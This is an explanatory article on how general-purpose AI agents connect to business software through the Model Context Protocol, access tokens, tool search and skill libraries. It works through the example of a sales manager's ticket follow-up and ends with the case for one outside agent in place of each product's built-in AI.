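# General-purpose AI agents that use outside services and skill libraries: reliability and control

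## How a general-purpose model reads and acts in outside services

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. This loop lets a general-purpose model, one not built for any particular product, search a company's files, look up its customers and write its email. Software companies also sell AI inside their products, so a business can either use each vendor's built-in AI feature or connect one outside agent to all its software.

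Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find out which large accounts filed support tickets this week and what the company promised them on the last renewal call, then email each one. The agent needs access to four services: the help desk software for the tickets, the customer database to identify large accounts and their contacts, the meeting transcripts to find the promises, and the manager's own mailbox to send the emails.

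### From text to action

A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent's model can request an action instead of answering, and it runs in a loop for as long as it keeps requesting actions. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop*, an explainer for software engineers, defines an agent solely by this loop, which ends when the model judges that the work is done.

The model never touches the help desk. Everything it produces is text, and other software has to turn that text into something that happens. Most business products already have an entrance for other programs, the application programming interface or API, which is the set of requests through which one program can read from another or act in it. A help desk's API might have one request that returns a week's tickets and another that closes a ticket. A tool call is the model's half of the arrangement: a structured request that names a function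 and gives its arguments, which the software around the model then executes. In the sales manager's job, the first one could reach the help desk like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "arguments": { "opened_after": "2026-11-30" }
  }
}
```

And the help desk could return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
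  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "Ticket 4471, Harlow Freight: invoices export twice" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Both messages are in JSON, a text format made of names and values. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that agents use to discover and call a service's tools. The "id" lets the software match an answer to its request. A real request also includes a short block of metadata.

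In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the software compares the model's request with the tool's declared format, finds the tool, runs it and returns the result to the model as a message. Failures go back the same way, which lets the model correct some of them. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, for example, an MCP server can return a result with "isError" set to true and a sentence about what was wrong, and the model can correct the date and try again. A model is much less likely to recover from requesting a tool that does not exist, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers these messages, puts such errors in a separate class.

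Each tool call and its result are added to a history, which is the model's only information about the job. The history has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. An hour of recorded conversation is roughly 9,000 words, so the transcripts of six hour-long renewal calls would add more than 50,000 words before the agent started writing any email. When space runs out, toolkits shorten or drop older parts of the history, and the model then works without whatever they removed.

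Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. In an August 2026 post on the protocol's roadmap, the Model Context Protocol maintainers noted that a server with a hundred tools fills part of the window before the user has asked anything, and that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. Skills (folders of written instructions) and tool search use less of the window by loading text only when a task calls for it.

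### Access tokens and scopes

An agent's software has to attach an access token to each request it sends to a service such as a help desk. The token is a credential that lets the software act in the service, and it comes with scopes, which list the actions the token allows. For example, a token might permit only reading tickets.

GitHub's *How to build secure and scalable remote MCP servers* describes how an agent gets an access token, a process similar to using "sign in with" on a website. The agent's software first contacts the service without a token. The service refuses and points it to the system that issues tokens. The software registers there automatically and opens a page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and agrees to the access. It then exchanges a one-time code for the token and attaches the token to every later request. Each token works for only one server, so the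 help desk's token won't work at the customer database. Even with a valid token, the service refuses requests that exceed the user's permissions. Since GitHub described this process, the July 2026 revision of the protocol has discouraged automatic registration in favour of a document in which the agent's software describes itself.

The model does not need to see the token. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) describes a vault for cloud agents. The user authorizes a service once, and the platform then inserts the credential into each connection and renews it. A server can also list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so the model in a read-only agent never sees a "close ticket" tool and cannot pick it. The standard makes this filtering optional.

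A token proves that a user once agreed to connect some software, but it is weaker evidence that the user wants a particular email sent to a particular customer. Google has made that gap its main argument for new rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes the company as saying that the older Workspace interfaces served "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent" (OAuth is the common standard for issuing such tokens).

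### Local and remote agents, and three ways to connect

A local agent runs on the user's computer, where the user's files and programs are. A remote agent runs on a server owned by its provider or the user's company, and reaches every service over the network. The sales manager's agent is remote, so it can keep working after the laptop is shut and can serve a whole department, but it has no programs or saved logins ready on a local disk.

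Anthropic's post sorts the available connections into three kinds. Anthropic makes the Claude models and created MCP, so it has a stake in the comparison, though the technical points are easy to check.

With direct API calls, the agent writes code that sends requests straight to the service. Most teams start this way, and it works well for one agent and one or two services. But each additional pairing of agent and service needs its own login handling, descriptions of what the service can do, and fixes for odd cases.

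Command-line tools are programs that a person or an agent operates by typing commands. Many vendors already have one, and an agent with access to a command line can use it immediately. They suit local agents best. The login usually sits in a file on disk, and an agent in a web page or a phone app has no command line to type into. (A remote agent can have one if its provider gives it a sandbox, an isolated computing environment of its own, so the split between local and remote is not quite the split between command lines and MCP.)

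An MCP server takes more effort to build, but any compatible agent can use it, wherever the agent runs. Anthropic advises vendors to group the server's tools by what a user is trying to do instead of copying the API. For example, one tool could turn a message thread into a bug report, which would take four separate requests through the API alone. Anthropic expects mature products to offer all three routes.

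Google makes a similar division, but it will also stop agents from calling Workspace APIs directly. Its MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and the rest of Workspace are for agents in the cloud or on the web, and its command-line tool is for agents on a user's machine, according to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026). From 1 February 2027, agents will have to use one or the other, while conventional applications keep the older interfaces, as Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports.

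### The Model Context Protocol, step by step

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the user deals with; it runs the model and keeps the conversation. A server is a program that offers one service's tools and is often run by that service's vendor. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. The sales manager's job therefore involves one host, four clients and four servers.

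A client first sends its server a "tools/list" request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of the arguments it accepts. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) reports that servers have also been able to publish skills since November 2026, a feature still in public beta. The host places the descriptions in the model's context window. The model reads them alongside the manager's request, chooses a tool and writes the call.

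The host then passes the call to the right client, which sends it to the server as "tools/call". The natural time for the host to ask the user for approval is before it passes on the call. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so hosts differ. The server checks the access token, usually makes an ordinary request to the product's own API, and returns the result. The client gives the result to the host, which adds it to the history, and the model takes its next turn.

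By design, a server receives only what the call contains. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server can access another. In the example, the help desk receives a search for this week's tickets but no information about renewal promises. Inside the host, however, the model has the ticket text, contract values and transcripts in one context window, and can write any of them into an email.

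A common protocol reduces the work of connecting agents to services. If 10 agents each need a custom link to each of 200 services, developers must build 10 × 200 = 2,000 links. With a shared protocol, every agent implements the client side once and every service implements the server side once, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 implementations. An eleventh agent would then need one new implementation instead of 200 new links. Two hundred services is a modest figure, since Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory alone.

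@IT, a Japanese technology site, calls N + M the idealized result, and that qualification seems right. Hosts do not all support every optional feature. In April 2026, for instance, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let servers send a user to a web page in the middle of a call, while other hosts were still adding support. Google's servers reject software that has not registered specifically as an agent. The figure of 210 also covers only the software that somebody has to write, so a company that connects one agent to 200 services still has to decide on 200 grants of access.

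Published figures for the protocol's use count downloads of the software kits that developers use to build clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), by two lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Earlier, on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported more than 400 million a month and the protocol's maintainers reported nearly 500 million. These two figures are compatible, since Anthropic gave only a minimum and did not specify which kits it counted.

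Download counts are weak evidence of how many people use a package, because automated build systems download it repeatedly. Counts of tool calls would be better evidence. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, but it does not give that level.

### What the revision of 28 July 2026 changed

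MCP has supported remote servers since March 2025, but its initial way of handling them suited a single machine better than a busy web service. A client first had to open a session by sending an introductory message. The server replied with a session ID, which the client attached to every later request.

This works when there is only one copy of the server. A popular service runs many copies behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among them, but only the copy that opened a session has a record of it. Operators could either make the load balancer send each client back to the same copy every time or build a shared session store that all the copies could read. Both options cost money and made it harder to add copies when traffic rose.

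Remote deployment may not strictly have needed the July change, since plenty of remote servers were running before it. Some operators did without sessions and lost features as a result. Supabase, a database company, did this, so its tools could not easily check with the user before acting. Sessions made growth harder at a time when traffic was multiplying.

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in the release post *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that it had removed the session and the introductory exchange. Every request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the list of features the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it and the load balancer can send requests to each copy in turn. In the sales manager's job, one copy of the help desk's server could handle the ticket search and another could handle a follow-up question, with the same result.

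Some tasks need memory between calls. The server now handles these by issuing a handle, an identifier that the model receives in one result and passes back as an argument later. For example, when the email server creates a draft, it might return "draft_812", and the model supplies that string when it asks to send the draft. The maintainers write, without giving measurements, that this has worked better than hidden sessions because the model can see the handle and carry it from tool to tool.

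The change also shifts work to tool developers. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026), a vice president at the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that a handle without limits or an expiry date could turn into a master key. The standard's guidance is to treat a handle as a name and check the caller's permission on every call. Another drawback, according to @IT, is that an application that keeps its working state in the conversation fills the context window faster as the exchange gets longer.

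Servers also needed a new way to ask the user a question during a call, because the old one relied on a connection that stayed open. A server can now respond to a call with a result marked "input_required" that includes its question. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

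Hosts can now cache tool lists. Each list comes with a lifetime, during which the host need not request it again, and a label that shows whether different users may share the stored copy. The lifetime in the standard's sample reply is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Servers should also keep their tools in the same order from one reply to the next, because model providers can often reuse earlier computation when the start of the text is unchanged, and reordering the list would prevent that.

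Some companies put gateways between agents and services to allow, refuse, record or charge for each call. The tool's name now travels in the request's header, where a gateway can read it without opening the contents. According to the May announcement of the draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers reject a request whose header and contents disagree, so an agent can't get past a gateway by naming one tool in the header and another in the contents.

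The revision broke compatibility with earlier software in several places. One of the smaller changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) is that if a connection fails before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again as a new one. Repeating a read, such as a ticket search, is harmless, but repeating an action, such as sending an email, could give the customer two copies unless the server has some way of recognizing the repeat.

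The revision still assumes, as the older design did, that a person with a browser is there to approve access, but a remote agent often works while its user is elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, lists identities for agents among its priorities. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027.

### The sales manager's request, call by call

Suppose 25 companies filed 40 tickets this week, and six of those companies are large accounts. The agent already has the four tool lists and would proceed roughly as follows.

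1. **Help desk, one call.** Search for tickets opened since Monday. Forty come back, with the names of the companies.
2. **Customer database, one call.** Look up the 25 companies. The database returns each one's contract value, renewal date and contact person, and the model picks out the six large ones.
3. **Meeting transcripts, six calls.** For each large account, search for the most recent renewal call.
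4. **Meeting transcripts, six calls.** Read each of the six transcripts and find what the company promised.
5. **Email, six calls.** Write a draft to each contact.
6. **Email, six calls.** Send the drafts.

That makes 26 calls from one request. The first 14 only read, and the last 12 change something. The agent cannot plan the whole sequence at the start because it does not know how many transcripts to look for until it has the database results. The manager also did not say how large a "large" account is, so the agent must find a definition in the database, ask, or guess. The help desk may have "Harlow Freight" where the database has "Harlow Logistics Ltd", and if the agent matches the wrong pair, one customer will read about promises made to another.

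How the job ends depends on who runs the email service. On Gmail in late November 2026, an agent using Google's own server would most likely not reach step 6. That server can search, read and label mail and create drafts, but Smith (2026) found in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that only Google's partners can use the tools for sending and replying. Where an agent can send, Google's servers and command-line tool require the user to confirm first. For most outside agents, then, the run would stop after 20 calls, leaving six drafts in the mailbox for the manager to read and send.

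## How skill libraries and on-demand tools let one model work with many services

The sales manager's agent uses tools from four services. A company that connects all its software will have many more tools, and their definitions can crowd other text out of the context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. These are unrelated to access tokens, which are credentials. The six renewal transcripts total roughly 54,000 words, or about 72,000 tokens.

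@IT describes how a company can end up with hundreds of tools almost by accident. Generator programs read an existing API's formal description and turn each endpoint (a type of request the API accepts) into a tool. An API with 200 endpoints becomes a server with 200 tools, without anyone having to rewrite the API.

How much text 200 tools take depends on the length of each definition, and published examples differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* counts 58 tools across five servers, including GitHub's and Slack's, that take about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has an API with about 2,500 endpoints. In *Code Mode*, Carey calculates that a tool for every endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens, or about 470 per tool. Even the shortest workable definitions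 would take about 244,000 tokens, or a little under 100 per tool, according to a copy of Cloudflare's own notes in Glama's directory, *Cloudflare MCP Server*.

| Assumed size of one definition | 200 tools | Share of a 200,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 98 tokens (Cloudflare's API, minimal) | 19,500 | 10% |
| 468 tokens (Cloudflare's API, full) | 93,600 | 47% |
| 948 tokens (Anthropic's five servers) | 190,000 | 95% |

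At the middle figure, 200 tools take more room than the six transcripts. At the highest, the transcripts no longer fit. Some models have windows large enough for both, but the cost remains because the software sends the definitions again on every turn. Over 26 turns, 190,000 tokens add up to almost 5 million. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* suggests prompt caching, which makes the repeated definitions cheaper by reusing earlier computation but doesn't free any space in the window.

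Anthropic reports that the most common mistakes are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when two tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

### Keeping definitions and results out of the window

The simplest remedy is to group tools by the user's intent. @IT cites a redesign that grouped 63 operations into five tools and fetched the detailed definitions only when the agent needed them. In the sales manager's job, the transcript vendor could replace "search recordings" and "read transcript" with one tool that takes an account and returns the relevant passages of its latest renewal call. The model would then make six calls instead of twelve, and read a few paragraphs per customer instead of the transcript of an hour-long conversation.

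The drawback is that the vendor has to foresee the request. A tool built for renewal calls doesn't help a manager who asks about onboarding calls. Someone also has to merge the endpoints, write the descriptions and decide how errors and permissions should work, so @IT treats generated servers as a starting point, particularly for large APIs. Anthropic accepts that grouping alone probably won't cover services with hundreds of distinct operations, such as Cloudflare or Amazon's cloud.

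Tool search keeps the full catalogue available but leaves tool definitions out of the context window until the model needs them. The developer marks most tools as deferred, so the model starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and perhaps a few tools that it uses constantly. When it needs another tool, such as one for looking up tickets, it sends a query. The platform compares the query with the names and descriptions in the catalogue and adds the full definitions of the matches to the window. In an Anthropic example with more than 50 tools, search reduced the tokens in the window before work began from about 77,000 to about 8,700, or by 89%. The company says that search typically cut definition tokens by more than 85% in its own tests.

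Search also improved accuracy on an internal test with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The developer was testing its own product, on models from 2025. The newer model gained much less, so the benefit to accuracy may shrink as models get better at handling long lists, but the saving in space does not depend on the model.

Search can also miss a tool when the query doesn't match the vendor's wording. The model then never receives the definition and may conclude that the service can't do the job. Anthropic's example of a bad entry is a tool called "query_db_orders" with the description "Execute order query". Carey adds that someone has to maintain and test the search function. Anthropic considers search hardly worth the extra step when there are fewer than about ten tools or when a job uses all of them.

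Neither remedy does anything about results. Forty tickets and 25 customer records enter the window in full, even though the model wants six names out of them. Letting the model write code deals with this. The model writes a script that makes several tool calls, the script runs in a sandbox, and only what it prints goes back to the model. For the first two steps of the sales manager's job, the script could be:

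```python
tickets = await search_tickets(opened_after="2026-11-30")
names = sorted({t["company"] for t in tickets})
accounts = await look_up_companies(names)
large = [a for a in accounts if a["contract_value"] >= 100_000]
print([(a["name"], a["contact"]) for a in large])
```

The model gets back six names and six contacts. Anthropic measured average use on complex research tasks at 43,588 tokens without this method and 27,297 with it, a fall of 37%. Accuracy on one internal test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. An earlier Anthropic post, *Code execution with MCP*, reports a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that figure comes from a single illustration in which an agent moves data from Google Drive to Salesforce, so the 37% is a better guide to the savings on a mixed workload.

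The script above can also drop a customer without reporting an error. If the help desk and the database have Harlow under different names, the lookup finds nothing and the script leaves Harlow out. A model reading both lists might notice the mismatch. Anthropic advises against using code where the model should reason about the intermediate results, as it clearly should when looking for a promise in a transcript. Anthropic also recommends code for operations that are safe to repeat, which rules out sending the emails this way.

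Cloudflare moved the same idea to the server. Its MCP server began with two tools, "search" and "execute", which together take about 1,000 tokens and reach all the API's roughly 2,500 endpoints. Carey gives the example of a request to protect a site against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. The model writes a few lines of JavaScript to filter the API's description, which stays on the server, and gets back ten endpoints that look relevant. It looks up the details of one, then uses "execute" to list the site's existing rules and read their settings. The job takes four tool calls. The code runs in a sandbox with no file system, and the user chooses the permissions when connecting. Cloudflare has since added a third tool for searching its documentation.

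The saving is 99.9% compared with one full tool per endpoint, and still over 99% compared with the minimal definitions. But this saving covers only one API. Each additional server brings its own definitions, which again take up space in the context window. A gateway checkpoint that reads only the tool's name also can't tell whether the code lists settings or deletes them, because the name is "execute" in both cases.

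### What a skill contains

These methods let an agent find the right operation among thousands, but it still lacks information about how the sales manager's company works. No tool definition contains the company's threshold for a large account, or its rule that staff must check a delivery date before repeating it to a customer. Someone has to write these down, and a skill is a format for doing so.

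A skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to open with a short header that gives the skill's name and description. The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, free-form metadata such as a version number, and a list of tools the agent may run without asking. That last field is experimental, and leaving a tool off the list doesn't block it.

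Below the header come instructions in ordinary language, with no rules about their form. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for the sales manager's weekly request might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: renewal-promise-follow-up
description: Finds large accounts that filed support tickets, checks
  what we promised them on the last renewal call, and drafts an email
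  to each. Use for requests about tickets, renewals or promises to
  customers.
metadata:
  version: "1.2"
---

1. Search the help desk for tickets opened in the period the user
   names. If the user names none, use Monday to today.
2. Match companies to the customer database by email domain, not name.
3. Keep accounts worth $100,000 a year or more.
4. Read each account's latest renewal call and list the promises with
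   timestamps. See references/promises.md for what counts as one.
5. Run scripts/check_recipients.py on the contacts.
6. Draft emails from assets/follow-up.md. Do not send them.

If an account has no renewal call on record, report it and draft
nothing.
```

Steps 2 and 3 settle two of the questions that the agent would otherwise have had to guess at or ask about.

### When each part loads

The format relies on progressive disclosure, which means loading text in stages. When the agent starts, the host loads only the name and description of each installed skill into the context window. For this skill, they take up about 70 tokens, and the specification allows for around 100.

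Then the manager asks which large accounts filed tickets this week. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions, selects this skill, and opens its SKILL.md with the same command it would use to read any file. This loads the rest of the file, perhaps 250 tokens, into the context window. The specification recommends keeping that part under 5,000 tokens.

The remaining files load only when the agent needs them. It reads the guide to promises when it gets to the transcripts, and the email template when it starts drafting. It runs the script that checks recipients without reading it, so only the script's output takes up space in the agent's context. If no large account filed a ticket, the agent stops after step 3 and uses none of the three files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) concludes that a skill can hold an effectively unlimited amount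 of material if the agent has a file system and can run code. A remote agent without a sandbox has to get the text some other way and cannot run the scripts.

In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each loading stage takes in a library of 163 research skills that they maintain. The names and descriptions take 14,246 tokens, about as much as 15 tools of the average size in Anthropic's example. The instruction files take 482,506 tokens and the reference documents nearly 2.5 million. A typical documented workflow uses ten skills at once and needs 47,706 tokens, a little under a quarter of a 200,000-token window. If the agent also loaded every reference file for those skills, 29 of the 46 workflows would exceed the window. The scheme therefore works only if the agent leaves most of the files unopened. They measured only document sizes and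 did not test how agents behave.

### How a skill differs from a tool, a prompt and training

A tool is a single operation that software carries out, whereas a skill is text that a model reads and interprets. The service can reject a badly formed tool call, but no equivalent check catches a model misreading a skill's instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, stating that a tool's format can be fully verified before use and a skill's only in part. A skill also doesn't give the agent access to a service, so the agent can't follow the sample skill without a connector to the help desk.

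A skill contains the same material as a prompt, and the sales manager could paste the six steps into the conversation each Monday. Instructions in a system prompt, the text a host places ahead of every conversation, take up space in full on every turn of every job, while a skill's full instructions take up space only in jobs that need them. Because the skill is a file with a name and a location, a colleague can install it and someone can correct it for everybody.

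A company could fine-tune a model (train it further on examples) until it followed the renewal procedure without opening a skill file or taking up room in its context. Badhe and colleagues argue that this is too slow for procedures that depend on tools, APIs and company conventions, which change faster than companies retrain models. With a skill, if the threshold for a large account rises to $150,000, the company edits one line of the file. The same file can also work with a different supplier's model, which is important to a customer who wants to use one agent with many products and be able to replace it.

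Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formally define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses actions, T is the condition under which the skill has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. In SKILL.md, the description serves as C, the instructions as π, and the name as a rudimentary R. The format has no field for T. Whoever writes the skill may include an instruction such as "stop after drafting" or forget to, and the omission matters when skills have to work together.

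### Adoption and distribution

Anthropic announced skills on 16 October 2025, after finding that Claude Code handled general work well but often lacked the procedures that business tasks require. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that within weeks outside developers had published thousands of skills and written software to load them into competing agents. In December, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found that OpenAI had added skills to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex without an announcement. He had expected other companies to copy the idea easily, since any agent that can read files can use a folder of instructions. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's API accepted skills by February 2026, and on 22 October that year the standard joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

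By then, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted skills. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. I think both qualities contributed to the quick adoption, because they leave a platform little to implement and much freedom in how to do it.

Agents now get skills in several ways. On Claude's business plans, an administrator can push skills to every user in an organization (The Decoder, *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*). A plugin can bundle skills with the connectors they rely on. Anthropic gives the example of its plugin for data analysts, which has ten skills and eight MCP servers for products such as Snowflake and BigQuery. Canva, Notion and Sentry each publish a skill alongside their connector. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) started OpenSharing, a protocol for exchanging skills, AI models and data between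 organizations.

An extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that lets connectors deliver skills became final on 13 September 2026, according to the working group responsible for it. The Agentic AI Foundation compares it to shipping the manual with the product. The group considered adding a new kind of object to the protocol but instead used resources, the read-only documents that servers could already offer. With the extension, a vendor can update a skill's instructions at the same time as its API. The working group cannot require hosts to load skills in any particular way.

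Public marketplaces are the most open route and the least orderly. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, collected every listing on one of them, skills.sh, which grew from 2,179 skills on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February, with 8,857 added on a single day. Almost half of the listings (46.3%) shared a name with at least one other. The median skill was short, at 1,414 tokens. Supply and demand matched poorly: the 567 web search skills averaged 1,268 installs each, against 114 for the 9,664 skills about software infrastructure. Attackers have also uploaded malicious skills.

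In October, Anthropic counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installs. An install puts a skill's folder where an agent can find it, but it isn't evidence that any agent ever opened the folder.

### Choosing among similar skills

An agent with the right skill installed may not open it. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each paired with a relevant skill. As in normal use, the model at first saw only the skill's name and description. GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. Four other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max) opened it in 32% to 45% of tasks in Claude Code and in 65% to 71% in Codex. Only the software around the models and skill files differed, so a skill may be portable as a file without producing the same behaviour everywhere. Even after opening the skill, the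 best combinations met only about 64% of its requirements, weighted by importance.

A large library also makes it harder to tell similar skills apart. *SkillZip* (2026) kept a set of queries fixed and enlarged the library around them from 200 skills to 100,000. SkillDAG, an existing search method used for comparison, ranked the right skill first for 72.1% of queries with 200 skills and 41.8% with 100,000. The rate at which it returned a similar but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2%. SkillZip's developers had an interest in showing the older method struggling, since they were proposing their own, which ranks sections of skills instead of whole ones. No company will install 100,000 skills, so the result at 200, a plausible size for a company's library, may be more relevant. Even there, the search failed to rank the right skill first for more than a quarter of queries.

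Descriptions can help an agent choose the right skill. Kassis and colleagues compared the wording of all 13,203 possible pairs in their library and found most descriptions quite distinct. The closest pair covered two chemistry toolkits, datamol and rdkit. In 33 cases, the description directed the agent to a neighbouring skill when that one suited the task better, but some close pairs had no such pointer. The team recommends installing only the skills a project needs, though they note that nobody has tested whether a smaller set improves selection.

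Another approach is to filter skills before ranking them. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system from the company Zep that first removes every skill the user isn't allowed to read, every retired version, every unapproved candidate and every skill with an unresolved conflict. It then ranks the rest, so a close match in wording cannot bring an excluded skill back. In a test on command-line tasks, *SkillRet* (2026) found that retrieved skills cut the agent's costs by 10% while its success rate stayed level.

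### Combining, updating and retiring skills

Real jobs often need several skills, and each has to produce something the next can use. If one skill produces a list of company names and the next expects account numbers, the job can fail even though both skills work correctly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that search methods look for relevant skills, when the agent needs skills that work together. The standard header doesn't help, because it has no fields for what a skill takes in, what it produces or when it has finished. Skills can also contradict each other, for instance if the marketing team's email skill requires a sales offer in every message and the renewal skill forbids one.

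New skills come from people who know the procedure, from agents that write down what worked, or from both. Kassis and colleagues usually start with a model's draft, then review it by hand and test it where they can. Jiang and colleagues treat writing as the early part of a cycle in which skills are then stored, retrieved, used, evaluated, and revised or retired. But Li (2026) observes in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, that many libraries are still static, meaning that people write the skills once, rarely issue new versions and seldom check them against what agents do with them.

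Skills go out of date when the services they describe change. If the help desk's vendor renames an argument of its search tool, the host fetches the new definition from the server, but a copy of a skill on someone's disk still has the old name. The model will probably get an error and correct itself. A change that produces no error does more damage. If the customer database starts recording the total value of a contract instead of its yearly value, a three-year deal at $40,000 a year appears as $120,000. The deal then passes step 3 of the sample skill, and the manager writes to the wrong customers.

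Delivering a skill through the connector would fix this if the skill covered only one vendor's product. But the renewal skill depends on four vendors, none of which has reason to know it exists, so the sales manager's company has to maintain it. Copies make upkeep harder because the specification doesn't require a version number, and a correction to the original doesn't reach copies that other people have published under the same name. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* finds no general method yet for keeping a library's search index and metadata consistent as people merge, revise and withdraw skills.

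Usage records at least make the damage traceable. Zep's system logs which version of a skill the agent used in each task, separately from the skills its search returned. With such a log, the company could find every email the agent drafted from the outdated threshold without rereading all the drafts.

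## The case for one general agent in place of each product's own AI

Alex Yumashev runs a help desk software company that, like most of its competitors, rushed to add AI features, and now advises other vendors against building chat assistants. Entrepreneur's *Stop Building AI Into Your Product. Let Your Customers Bring Their Own* argues that business customers already have an assistant, usually Claude, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, so a vendor should make its product easy for that assistant to use. Yumashev calls this "bring your own agent", after the older practice of letting staff bring their own phones and laptops to work. For the vendor, it mostly means running an MCP server.

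Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot and agents, expects agents to become the main users of much software, according to Antena 3's *„90% din ce fac a fost deja înlocuit”*. He also wants Copilot to be the agent people open first, and described it to GeekWire as "the front door to basically everything". Copilot would connect to Microsoft's business software through MCP servers, and to Salesforce and ServiceNow through connectors. OpenAI's Frontier platform similarly links data warehouses, customer databases and ticketing tools so that agents work from the same information about the business. Fortune (2026) interpreted it as a bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise".

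Everyone making this case has something to gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell model use, so they earn more when customers connect more products. Microsoft sells the assistant, many of the products it connects to and the computing they run on. Yumashev sells no model, but would save the cost of building an assistant that could compete with theirs. A vendor as large as Salesforce might decide that building its own is worth the cost.

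### Joining data that no single product holds

The sales manager's request is based on Yumashev's example. The help desk's built-in assistant could find the week's 40 tickets and the 25 companies that filed them, but everything else the job needs is in other products. The assistant could rank the companies by number of tickets, but a small customer can file many tickets. Only one of the 26 calls in the full job goes to the help desk.

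Four built-in assistants could do the job if the manager copied the results from one to the next, pasting 25 names into the database's assistant, six names into the transcript assistant, and the promises into the email assistant. None of this is hard, but anything the manager forgets to paste is lost, and the manager has to do it all again next Monday.

The example shows that the job needs an agent with access to all four services, but not that the agent has to come from outside. TechRadar's *Zendesk becomes the latest to adopt MCP to futureproof customers* reports that Zendesk, a large help desk vendor, has announced an MCP server, which gives outside agents access to tickets, and an MCP client, which lets Zendesk's own agents reach other systems. With the client, a Zendesk agent could look up the contracts and read the transcripts itself.

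The stronger argument for a single agent is that it needs fewer connections. Yumashev imagines a company with eight or ten business tools. If each of ten products had a built-in agent that had to reach the other nine, the company would have to set up and review 10 × 9 = 90 connections, while one outside agent would need ten. Few companies would want all 90, but even three vendors' agents with full reach would need 27, and the manager might get a different answer from each.

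### What the customer has already paid for and approved

Yumashev also argues that somebody in IT or finance has already chosen the company's assistant, signed the contract, put the assistant through a security review and rolled it out to staff. A vendor's assistant still has to go through all of these steps.

The claim about payment is the weakest part of the case. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft explains value of E7 usage-based pricing* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said all the company's per-user products will come to charge for usage as well. The existing contract therefore covers a seat and some use, and heavy use costs extra. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial chief used about $100 of credits to have Copilot research a speech, make the slides and build a 3D demo. A weekly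 round-up of tickets is a much smaller job, but it is also charged by usage. Supporters can reply that vendors charge for use of their built-in assistants too, and that a finance department can track one usage bill more easily than ten.

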